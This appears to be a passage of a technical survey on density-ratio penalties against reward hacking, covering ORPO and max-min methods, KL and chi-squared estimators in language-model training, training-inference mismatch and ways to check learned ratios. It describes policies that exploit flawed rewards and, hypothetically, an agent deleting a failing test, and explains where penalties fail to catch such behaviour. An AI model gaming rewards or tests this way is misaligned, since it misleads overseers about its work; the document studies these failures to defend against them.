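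ORPO calculates penalties on the same trajectories it uses to train the discriminator, so these errors would go directly into the policy's reward. They would penalise ordinary and unusual behaviour alike, which could be why ORPO* earned less in traffic. Alternatively, its ratios may have been more accurate, and an accurate penalty may rule out some useful behaviour. The rewards alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

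### Measuring unseen mass with the discriminator

The drop in unseen mass isn't strong evidence for fuller training, because the measurement depends on a discriminator. In the gridworld, Liu, Sun and Zheng could list the state-action pairs that were missing from 1,000 reference trajectories. In continuous environments, almost every exact state is new, so they counted a point as unseen if the discriminator's output there was infinite or diverged numerically.

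In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a ratio becomes infinite when its logarithm exceeds about 88 nats, so a point with an output of 20 nats, a ratio of nearly 500 million, would count as seen. The discriminator can also produce an infinite ratio at a point the reference policy visits, if a steep output extrapolates badly.

The traffic measurements also vary erratically. In a separate test, Liu, Sun and Zheng ran ORPO at nine penalty strengths, with five random seeds each. The unseen mass ranged from $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$ to $7.6 \times 10^{-3}$, a factor of 19, with no clear trend as the penalty grew. The halving from ORPO to ORPO* is modest compared with that variation.

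The training loss also can't show whether the estimates at these points are accurate. If a discriminator correctly recognised all of ORPO's unseen mass in traffic, its loss would fall by less than 0.0003. A designer could therefore reduce the loss a great deal without improving these estimates, or improve them with no visible effect on the loss.

In the glucose and pandemic environments, the discriminator classified no points from any policy as unseen. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest that the network was not fully trained or that it can't recognise rare events outside the reference policy's range. A third possibility is that these policies stayed within the range of the reference data.

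For glucose, the original accuracy check supports the third explanation, because the discriminator's outputs were close to the exact log-ratios. Longer training also did little to improve the loss or change the reward. The original discriminator was probably adequate for the glucose policy, although the check could have missed large errors at rare points.

The check doesn't extend to the traffic environment, where the loss fell sharply with more training. The two findings are compatible because a method's discriminator can be adequate in one environment and undertrained in another. Determining whether it was undertrained in traffic would require training a new discriminator on fresh samples from ORPO's final policy and testing it on held-out samples.

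### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng's max-min method considers every true reward that has the assumed correlation $r$ with the proxy, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable one. As before, let $\tilde Z$ be the proxy reward rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $g = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde Z]$ be the trained policy's gain in standard deviations. The worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

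$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \parallel \mu_{\text{ref}}) - g^2}$$

The shift in behaviour is $w-1$, and its mean square under the reference policy is $\chi^2$. The part of the shift proportional to the proxy has mean square $g^2$, which leaves $\chi^2-g^2$ for the rest. The true reward also has a part proportional to the proxy, of size $r$, and an unknown part of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In the worst case, the unknown part is exactly opposed to the rest of the shift.

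Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is looser because it attributes all of $\chi^2$ to the unknown part. In the robot example from the previous section, replacing poor work with good work has a guaranteed gain of 0.20 under the new formula, compared with 0.17 under their bound. For the policy that always exploits the loophole, the new formula predicts the actual change of −4.95, while their bound gives −6.5.

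The formula also provides a check on the discriminator. Since $\chi^2$ can't be smaller than $g^2$, an estimate below $g^2$ must be wrong. For the policy that exploits the loophole, $g^2$ is about 20. A discriminator whose output is 2 nats too low gives a divergence of 12.5, so the check would catch the error. An estimate of 30 would pass the check, even though the true divergence is 99.

The max-min method had a far better estimated worst-case return than ORPO. In traffic it scored −268, compared with −19,600 for ORPO and −13,500 for ORPO*. In the pandemic it scored −63, compared with −5.3 million for ORPO and −4.5 million for ORPO*. Max-min also had no detected unseen mass in traffic and the lowest unseen mass in the gridworld, at $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

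These scores would require estimating very large ratios more precisely than is plausible. By the formula above, ORPO's score in traffic corresponds to an estimated chi-squared divergence of about 420 million. If the trained policy spent all its time in a region that 40,000 reference samples had missed, those samples would show only that the ratio was at least about 13,000, and any higher estimate would depend on how the network extrapolates.

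In the pandemic environment, ORPO's score implies a divergence of about $5.5 \times 10^{13}$, which requires at least one log-ratio above 31 nats. Liu, Sun and Zheng describe the discriminator's outputs there as small, which is hard to reconcile with a log-ratio that large.

The reference policy has a worst-case return of 0 because its shift and gain are both zero. All the max-min policies, including those trained from a copy of the reference policy, had negative estimated worst-case returns. Training therefore produced policies that scored worse on the estimated objective than the unchanged reference policy.

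A variant called linear max-min assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This excludes many strange rewards, and the worst-case return over the proxy's features rose to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. When Liu, Sun and Zheng used the true reward's features instead, the worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the positive results depend on the designer listing the right features.

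### A test at the most cautious setting

A clear practical advantage of max-min over ORPO is that $r$ can be chosen without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng choose it by the estimated worst-case return, and their chosen policies beat the reference policy in all four environments. But performance is sensitive to $r$. They trained max-min at nine values of $r$, and ORPO at the nine penalty strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues' formula gives for the same values. The table shows how many settings gave a higher true reward than the reference policy.

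| Environment | ORPO, out of 9 | Max-min, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 | 2 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 3 |
| Glucose | 6 | 3 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 5 |

Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the formula confines ORPO to a narrow range of strengths, and that in practice a designer would search more widely. ORPO's gridworld score of 9.10 shows that a good setting exists, but finding it the way the original experiments did requires the true reward.

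The most cautious setting, $r = 0.1$, tests the learned penalty without tuning. If the actual correlation is at least 0.1 and the reference policy covers everything the trained policy does, the best policy under an exact penalty can't earn less true reward than the reference policy. But ORPO earned less than the reference policy in all four environments, though only narrowly in the pandemic one. Max-min earned even less than ORPO in all four. In glucose, for example, its true reward was −169,300, compared with −79,700 for the reference policy. In the gridworld, both methods failed almost completely.

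Either the estimated ratios were wrong or the policy training failed to optimise the objective. Slow policy training alone can't explain the traffic, glucose and pandemic results, because training in those cases started from the reference policy and made it worse. The max-min results also show that training the discriminator more fully did not solve the problem.

### When no penalty strength works

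An accurate estimate doesn't help if the constraint itself favours the wrong policy. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested the constraint separately from the discriminator, using occupancies counted in four small gridworlds. The test was whether any penalty strength would rank a policy that does the task properly above both the reference policy and a policy that hacks the reward.

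In each gridworld, they trained three policies. The frozen policy, which served as the reference, learned in a safe version of the environment without the loophole. The hacking policy learned from the flawed reward, and the desired policy learned from the true reward. They estimated each policy's occupancy and its return $J$ under the flawed reward from 1,000 episodes. They then looked for a penalty strength $\lambda > 0$ at which the desired policy had the highest value of $J - \lambda D$, where $D$ is either the KL divergence from the frozen policy or the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

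To be random enough to compare, the policies either chose actions with probabilities that rise with the actions' estimated values (softmax) or took a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable strength existed.

| Action choice | Divergence | Moving a box | Absent supervisor | Watering tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
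| Softmax | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Over all combinations, 42 of 160 cases had a suitable strength. Opryshko and colleagues looked for a separate strength in each run, so the table doesn't show that one strength would work across runs.

The reason follows from two inequalities. Let the subscripts $O$, $F$ and $H$ stand for the desired, frozen and hacking policies. To beat the frozen policy, the desired policy needs $\lambda < (J_O-J_F)/D_O$. If the hacking policy is further from the frozen policy than the desired one is, beating the hacking policy requires $\lambda > (J_H-J_O)/(D_H-D_O)$. When hacking earns the higher flawed reward, both conditions can hold only if

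$$\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O} > \frac{J_H-J_F}{D_H}$$

The desired policy must gain more flawed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. In the robot example, replacing poor work with good work gains 0.99 at a distance $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 0.995, or about 1 per unit. Exploiting the loophole gains 4.95 at a distance of 9.95, or about 0.5 per unit. Any strength between 0.44 and 0.995 ranks the three policies correctly.

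If the loophole pays 12 instead of 5, exploiting it gains about 1.2 per unit, so no penalty strength works, even with exact ratios. The proxy still has a correlation of 0.23 with the true reward, so it meets the definition of a correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still holds, but the penalty it prescribes is so strong that the reference policy scores higher than both alternatives, so the constraint prevents the improvement along with the reward hacking.

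The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld has the same problem. A diamond is worth 1 and a rock −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. Hacking raises the apparent reward so much that no constraint strength worked in any run.

The test compares only three policies, so ORPO might find a fourth that improves on the reference policy without hacking, or a new way to hack that scores above all three. The test also doesn't use a discriminator, but its counted occupancies still have sampling errors. If the desired policy visits a pair that the frozen policy's 1,000 episodes miss, the estimated ratio there is infinite, and the result depends on how the calculation treats such pairs.

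Opryshko and colleagues' own method uses no penalty for distance from a reference policy. Before the learner stores a new experience, the method trains two copies of the learner, one with that experience and one without, and scores both using the learner's current reward estimates. It rejects the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. The method needs initial data free of reward hacking, and in the tomato gridworld it also needed a model of the environment unaffected by the loophole.

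The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the disagreement with Laidlaw and colleagues, whose penalty worked well in a similar tomato gridworld. Their reference policy had already learned from the true reward and then took a random action 10% of the time, so the desired policy was the same policy without the random actions. With four possible moves, removing the randomness raises the probability of the best move from 0.925 to 1, which gives an action ratio of only 1.08. Always choosing a move that the reference policy makes only by chance gives a ratio of 40. The penalty was therefore small for the improvement and large for a detour to the loophole. A reference policy that has learned little of the task does not provide this advantage, even if the designer estimates the ratio accurately.

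## Language models: known token probabilities and what remains to be estimated

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Engineers can calculate the same response's probability under the reference model and divide one by the other, which gives the density ratio for any single response without a discriminator. They still have to average that ratio over responses and turn the average into a training signal, and both steps can go wrong even when every ratio is exact.

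### One-turn answers

Suppose a chatbot receives a prompt $x$ and gives one response $y$. Its occupancy is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response, and both models face the same prompts, so

$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{p_0(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The occupancy ratio therefore equals the action ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the two are equal for every f-divergence when the whole response counts as one action. They also prove this for the KL divergence when each token counts as a separate action. In that case the state is the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce, so there is no need to average over different paths to the same state.

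The size of a chi-squared penalty depends on whether engineers sum it over tokens or compute it for whole responses. If the chi-squared divergence between the two models' token distributions is 0.01 at every position, the sum over 500 tokens is 5, but the divergence between whole responses is $1.01^{500}-1$, or about 144.

Known probabilities also solve the problem of regions missing from the reference sample. In the earlier example with a ratio of 100,000, we needed 100 million reference samples to expect a single visit to the region. With a language model, one response from the trained model in that region is enough, because we can calculate that response's probability under the reference model.

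### Two penalties on a small chatbot

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxy reward model 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward.

Without a penalty, the true reward fell from the reference model's 16.37 to 9.16. At the best penalty strengths, it reached 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27. Ease of tuning is a stronger reason to prefer chi-squared. It beat the reference model at five of nine strengths, which spanned a factor of 100, while KL did so at two.

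In a separate test, another language model judged the responses. In the median run, it preferred the chi-squared model to the reference model 52.8% of the time, and the KL model to the reference model 51.5% of the time. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, a clear case of reward hacking. The gains were small, and the "true" reward is itself only a better proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a policy trained directly on the "true" reward because they found that, with enough training, a policy could hack that reward too.

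Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried an ensemble of reward models on this task. Its true reward was only slightly higher than the reference model's, and its estimated worst-case return was lower than their max-min method's.

### Averaging exact ratios

Nobody can add up the ratio over every possible response, so engineers estimate the KL divergence from responses that the trained model happens to write. Three estimators are common, known as k1, k2 and k3:

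$$k_1 = \log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac1w - 1 + \log w$$

The first is just the log-ratio, whose average is the KL divergence. The third adds $1/w - 1$, which averages zero because

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac1w\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = 1$$

as long as the trained model can still write everything the reference model can. This makes k3 unbiased as well, and it is never negative. To get k2, write $1/w$ as $e^{-\log w}$ and expand it. Since the average of $1/w$ is 1, the averages of $\log w$ and $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ must nearly agree when all ratios are close to 1.

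Two small examples show when these estimators work. In the first, the reference model chooses each of two answers half the time, and the trained model chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The true divergence is 0.020 nats. In the second, the trained model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and the reference model 0.001% of the time, a ratio of 1,000. The true divergence is 0.059 nats.

| Estimator | Mild shift: average | Mild shift: standard deviation | Harmful answer: average | Harmful answer: standard deviation | Estimate from a batch without the harmful answer |
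|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.020 | 0.199 | 0.059 | 0.69 | −0.010 |
| k2 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.239 | 2.4 | 0.00005 |
| k3 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.059 | 0.59 | 0.00005 |

For the mild shift, k3 has a spread 36 times smaller than k1, which explains its popularity. For the rare harmful answer, k3 is hardly better than k1. More than half of all batches of 64 responses don't contain the harmful answer, and k3 then gives an estimate about 1,200 times too low, with no variation to suggest a problem. A negative k1 estimate is at least recognizably wrong, because the divergence can't be negative.

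*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the variance by averaging exactly over all next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled token. If the harmful answer in the example starts with a different token from the usual one, this method includes its contribution in every batch. It can still miss a harmful continuation that follows a rarely sampled opening.

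### Turning the estimate into a gradient

Training requires the gradient of the divergence, and an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still give a biased estimate of that gradient. Changing the model changes both the probability ratio of each response and how often the model writes it. Automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the ratio if engineers add the estimator to the loss, while policy training accounts only for the change in frequency if they subtract it from the reward.

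We can calculate what each choice does when a whole response counts as one action. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the log-probability of a sampled response. A negative number means the penalty pushes it up. The last column shows the quantity that the average push reduces. "Forward KL" is the divergence of the reference model from the trained one, and "reverse KL" is the intended divergence of the trained model from the reference.

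| Penalty | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 10,000 | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| k2 in the loss | −4.6 | 4.6 | 9.2 | Reverse KL |
| k3 in the reward | 94 | 3.6 | 8.2 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| k3 in the loss | −99 | 0.99 | 1.0 | Forward KL |

Although k2 is a biased estimator, it has the correct gradient when used in the loss. The unbiased k3 has the wrong gradient in both the loss and the reward. In the reward, k3 pushes hardest against responses that have already become far too rare. In the loss, its push against a response never exceeds 1, so it resists a ratio of 10,000 hardly more than a ratio of 100, whereas a safety constraint needs resistance that keeps growing with the ratio.

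Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at several penalty strengths. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every strength. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward led to better models. At the weakest penalty, it gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average relative gain in accuracy over k3 in the loss of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. The study didn't measure safety.

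The widely used training algorithm GRPO puts k3 in the loss, while RLOO and Reinforce++ put k1 in the reward, according to *SeRL* (2025). The force of the "KL penalty" used to train many models has therefore leveled off at large ratios.

This includes the KL models of Laidlaw and colleagues, who put k3 in the loss. Their chi-squared loss was $w + 1/w - 2$, whose gradient with respect to $\log w$ is $w - 1/w$, or about 100 at a ratio of 100. On fresh samples, the loss's average gradient is that of the forward KL plus half that of the chi-squared divergence. The experiment therefore compared forward KL with and without a chi-squared term, and it doesn't show how chi-squared would compare with the KL penalty in the theory. The chi-squared loss also omits the square root that their theorem requires.

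### When two programs disagree about a probability

Large training systems usually run two programs, one that generates responses quickly and one that calculates gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, to which one program assigned a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0.

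Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap between the log-probabilities computed by the training program and those computed by the program that generates text. The gap was below 0.001 nats per token when the generator used 16-bit numbers and about 0.02 nats when it used 8-bit numbers to save computation. Over a long response, the 8-bit gap added up to 8.9 nats, a factor of more than 7,000. If engineers took the trained model's probabilities from one program and the reference model's from the other, the density ratio would be off by that factor. Taking both from the training program avoids this error, but the ratio then describes a slightly different model from the one that generates the text.

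The second source of mismatch is delay, because many systems let the generator keep old weights while training continues. In an extreme test, Li and colleagues kept the generator on its initial weights for 40 training steps, and the gap over a response grew by about 0.7 nats per step.

The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by $\min(p/q,\,2)$, where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $q$ is the generator's. Like other clipping, the limit of 2 reduces variance but leaves large mismatches mostly uncorrected. An alternative, centering, subtracts the generator's average gradient at each position. The table gives test accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training without mismatch reached 46.5%.

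| Correction | 8-bit generator | Generator with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Both corrections removed nearly all of the effect of rounding, even though the gap over a long response was 8.9 nats. A model can evidently learn well from ratios that would be far too inaccurate to enforce a limit on individual responses. Delay did more damage because each flawed update widens the gap for the next one.

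Li and colleagues also tracked the effective sample size, the share of the data that still counts after weighting. It equals $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of the training model's token probabilities from the generator's, so it falls below one half when $\chi^2$ passes 1. With a larger model this happened at step 11, the same step at which the truncated weights stopped keeping the model close to mismatch-free training. The average log-ratio then had a magnitude of only 0.15 nats per token. With normally distributed log-ratios, the effective sample size would still have been 74%, so a few large ratios caused most of the loss. Copying the new weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size fell below one half prevented later collapses. A KL divergence measured on the generator's own text did not reveal the collapses that this prevented.

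*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that token weights correct only the probability of the next token given the text so far, not how often the model reaches that text. Correcting that frequency too means multiplying the weights along the response, which makes the variance grow as it does in off-policy evaluation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncated weights sometimes only delay a collapse.

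### Chi-squared in preference training

Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed using chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence when training language models on human preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the work as primarily theoretical and its algorithm as similar to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

The argument for a chi-squared penalty is that a large error in the reward distorts the best policy less than it would with a KL penalty. Let a response's advantage $A$ be its reward minus the average reward. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy has a ratio proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$. With a chi-squared penalty of strength $\alpha$, the ratio is $1 + A/\alpha$, as in COptiDICE. Suppose we set both penalties so that a response with an advantage of 1 becomes 11 times as common. If the reward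 model mistakenly gives a nonsense response an advantage of 5, the chi-squared policy produces it 51 times as often as the reference model does, and the KL policy produces it $11^5$, or about 161,000, times as often. If the reference model produces the nonsense once in a billion responses, the rate rises to one in 20 million with chi-squared and one in 6,200 with KL.

The chi-squared ratio is still unbounded if the reward error is unbounded. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues also requires an f-divergence. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that this requirement rules out their own square-root penalty.

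### Matching ratios to safety labels

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses density-ratio losses to train a model directly on preferences and safety labels. Each example has a prompt, a more helpful response $y_w$, a less helpful response $y_l$, and their safety labels $s_w$ and $s_l$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). The intended reward is $r - Cs$, where $r$ is helpfulness, $s$ is the safety label and $C$ is the penalty for an unsafe response. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ relative to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-Cs)/\beta}$.

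Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the unknown normalising constant. If people prefer one response to another with odds of $e^{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}$, the standard assumption in this field, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{P(y_l \text{ preferred})}{P(y_w \text{ preferred})} = \left[\frac{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]^{\beta} e^{-C(s_w-s_l)}$$

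The two models' probabilities give the right side, $R$, exactly. The left side comes from the data and is unknown for any one pair of responses. Training makes the two sides agree by minimising a Bregman divergence. Swapping the roles of the two responses turns $R$ into $1/R$, which gives a loss that depends on $R$ alone. With the logistic Bregman divergence, this loss reproduces SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety term had been a heuristic.

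When the model still favours the unsafe response in a pair, $R$ is large, and the loss determines how much weight the pair gets. The logistic weight, $R/(1+R)$, levels off at 1 as $R$ increases. Nguyen and colleagues use $(R^{1+\lambda}+R^{-\lambda})/4$, which keeps growing with $R$.

A very large $C$ would enforce strict safety but make training numerically unstable. Nguyen and colleagues therefore edit the data first and then train with a moderate $C$. They swap the two responses in a pair when the more helpful one is unsafe and the other is safe, and they drop pairs in which both are unsafe.

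The experiments used models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and about 27,000 training pairs. BSO scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than SafeDPO, two other safety methods and plain fine-tuning. For the smaller model, the best settings were $C=30$ and $\lambda=0.2$. Harmlessness fell when $C$ reached 40, and both scores dropped sharply when $\lambda$ reached 0.6.

The narrow range is unsurprising. The two models are identical at the start of training, so for a safe response paired with an unsafe one, $R = e^{30}$, about $10^{13}$. The published formula gives that pair about $10^{15}$ times the weight of an ordinary one, so stable training must depend heavily on limits on the size of each update. The scores come from learned judges and one response per prompt, so they are better evidence of average behaviour than of rare harm. The method fits the ratios of labelled pairs,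 so it does not directly limit the model's ratio for an unlabelled kind of response.

### Agents that act over many turns

When an agent runs commands and reads the results, its transcript contains text that the model didn't write. The environment's probabilities for that text cancel, as in off-policy evaluation, so engineers can still calculate the exact ratio of a complete transcript from the tokens that the model wrote.

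The transcript ratio also gives a bound on how far outcomes can shift on average, because grouping transcripts by outcome cannot increase the KL or chi-squared divergence. But much of the transcript divergence may come from wording. At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over 5,000 model-written tokens is 100 nats, even if the agent does exactly what the reference would have done in slightly different words. A penalty strict enough to control outcomes this way could prevent almost any learning.

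A designer who cares about outcomes needs the ratio for reaching a state, such as one in which the agent has deleted a failing test. Many transcripts lead there. If $W$ is the ratio of a whole transcript, the state's ratio satisfies

$$\frac{1}{w(s)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac1W \,\Big|\, \text{the transcript reaches } s\right]$$

This average can be badly wrong even though every $W$ in it is exact. Suppose the trained agent deletes the test in 10% of runs and the reference agent in 0.1%, so the true ratio is 100. Both agents delete it either with a shell command or by editing the file, and the trained agent uses the command in 99.9% of its deletions, while the reference agent does so in only 0.1%. The transcript ratios are then about 100,000 for the command and 0.1 for the edit. With 100 deletions by the trained agent, there is a 90% chance that all of them use the command, which makes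 the estimate about 100,000, a thousand times too high. Averaging $W$ over the reference agent's deletions instead usually gives about 0.1, a thousand times too low.

When the designer can name an outcome, it is simpler to run both agents and count how often it occurs. A constraint against unforeseen harm must also cover states nobody has named, so it again requires a discriminator. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy and action penalties to diverge as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use, and they suggest penalising occupancy in those cases. A discriminator that reads transcripts could separate the two agents by their phrasing, much as the robot-arm discriminator memorised the positions of irrelevant blocks. Showing it only the agents' effects, such as changed files and sent messages, would remove that shortcut, but the designer would then have to decide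 which effects to record.

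## Checking a learned ratio and bounding the ratio by design

A designer can test a discriminator before relying on it, whether its inputs are an agent's transcripts or a robot's states. But most standard tests average over many points, so they can miss errors at the rare, large ratios that matter most for safety. Some designs depend less on the estimate's accuracy. One sets its alarm threshold on separate data, and others cap the ratio through the way the policy chooses actions.

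Two faulty estimators help compare the tests. A constant estimator returns 1 everywhere, although the two policies differ. A nearly exact estimator is wrong only in the unseen region from the section on sample size, where the trained policy spends 0.1% of its time. It returns 13 there instead of the true ratio of 100,000.

### Loss and calibration on held-out data

The held-out loss is the discriminator's loss on episodes it did not train on, and it can reveal memorisation. In the earlier example, the discriminator memorised samples from two identical policies and had a training loss of 0.2. If it is just as confident about new samples, its held-out loss is about 2.45, which is worse than guessing. The designer should hold out whole episodes, because a step from the middle of a training episode closely resembles steps the discriminator has already seen. Maier and Spannowsky (2026), in *Post-training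 weight repair for simulation-based inference*, take the same precaution in particle physics by keeping different reconstructions of one simulated collision in the same data split.

Errors at large ratios barely change the loss. For the nearly exact estimator, the loss is only 0.00007 above its minimum. Some studies instead report a held-out log-likelihood, which rises with the estimated ratios at points from the target distribution. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) cautions that this score is invalid for ratios that aren't normalised. Multiplying every estimate by 10 would raise the score by 2.3 nats without making any ratio more accurate.

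A calibration test sorts held-out points into bins by the discriminator's predicted probability that they come from the trained policy. If the discriminator predicts 90% for the points in a bin, about 90% of them should come from that policy. With equal sample sizes, the constant estimator passes because it predicts 50% everywhere and half of all points come from the trained policy.

In the unseen region, the nearly exact estimator predicts a 93% chance that a point came from the trained policy. About 40 of the 40,000 held-out points from the trained policy lie there, and probably none from the reference policy. All 40 points in the bin would then come from the trained policy, when the prediction implies about 37. A correct prediction of 93% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so the test gives only weak evidence of an error, even though the ratio is wrong by a factor of nearly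 8,000.

### The average that should equal 1

The true ratio averages 1 over the reference policy's points. If the estimates average 2, the designer can halve them all. Checking the average catches errors that the loss can miss. *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (2022) shows that, for one established loss, two estimators can have the same loss but different normalising constants. However, *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) points out that a few rare events with large ratios can dominate the average. If the estimates for those events are wrong, rescaling can make the estimates for ordinary events less accurate.

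The test can also miss large errors in regions that the reference policy rarely reaches. Each region adds its reference probability times its ratio to the average, which equals the trained policy's probability of being there. The unseen region adds $10^{-8} \times 100{,}000 = 0.001$, and it would add the same amount if its ratio were 10 million and its reference probability $10^{-10}$. The nearly exact estimator therefore averages 0.999, and the constant estimator averages exactly 1. In practice, a sample of 40,000 reference points almost certainly contains none from the region, so the estimate there doesn't affect the test result.

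A designer can extend the test by weighting reference points by the estimated ratio and comparing the weighted averages of many features with their averages under the trained policy. *Causal Density Functions* (2026) notes that close agreement validates only the averages tested, not the whole ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports a single run in which a least-squares estimator satisfied every averaging identity to within numerical noise but failed the test of accuracy at individual points.

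Histograms of the estimated log-ratios take little computation and can show where the estimates lack supporting data. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) compares the histograms for points from each distribution and treats a lack of overlap as a warning that the distributions share little support. For a safety constraint, the points to inspect are those from the trained policy whose estimated ratio is higher than at any reference point, because the estimates there are largely extrapolation.

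### Routine checks in particle physics

Physicists routinely run such checks in simulation-based inference, where they can simulate observations under a theory but can't calculate the probability of what they observe. They train classifiers on simulated collisions to estimate the ratio of the probabilities that two theories assign to an observation. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), from one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, explains why accuracy matters more here than in older analyses. Poor training makes a measurement less sensitive if the network only helps to sort collisions into a histogram, but it can bias the result if the network's output enters the likelihood directly.

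Besides checking calibration and normalisation, the ATLAS team weight one type of simulated collision by the estimated ratio and check that its histograms match those of the other type, including the histogram of a quantity that the network did not receive as an input. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) had already proposed this kind of test. To find mismatches across many variables at once, the team suggest training an independent classifier to separate the reweighted collisions from the target sample. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random point from one sample above a random point from the other, which is 0.5 if the ratio is perfect.

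The constant estimator fails this test whenever the policies differ noticeably, because its weights leave the reference sample unchanged. The nearly exact estimator would raise the score to only about 0.5005, an increase too small to distinguish from random variation, which is about 0.002 with 40,000 points per sample. Inspecting the classifier's most confident predictions works better than using the overall score, because a designer would find 40 trained-policy points and no reweighted reference points in the unseen region.

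The ATLAS analysis also measures agreement between independently trained networks. Each ensemble contains 500 networks trained on resampled data, and training them took about 4,000 hours of GPU time. If their predictions for an event vary widely, there was too little training data near it. Close agreement is weaker evidence that there was enough. The networks share an architecture, and resampling can't add reference points to an empty region, so all 500 could return about 13 where the true ratio is 100,000.

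Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles*, distinguish uncertainty, which shrinks with more data, from mismodelling, which doesn't. They fit a weight to each network in an ensemble and derive a confidence interval for the ratio, but the interval is valid only if some weighted sum of the networks' outputs equals the true log-ratio.

Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara (2026), in *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation*, checked their two learned ratios on a problem with known densities. The ratios averaged 0.9992 and 0.9998. The final measurement was 1.24, compared with 1.19 from the exact densities, a small difference given the statistical uncertainty of 0.56. When they estimated the two densities separately, the measurement was about 3. They note that separately trained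 density models can pass many checks on individual variables while their ratio stays biased, and that normalising a ratio doesn't repair local errors.

### Planting a shift of known size

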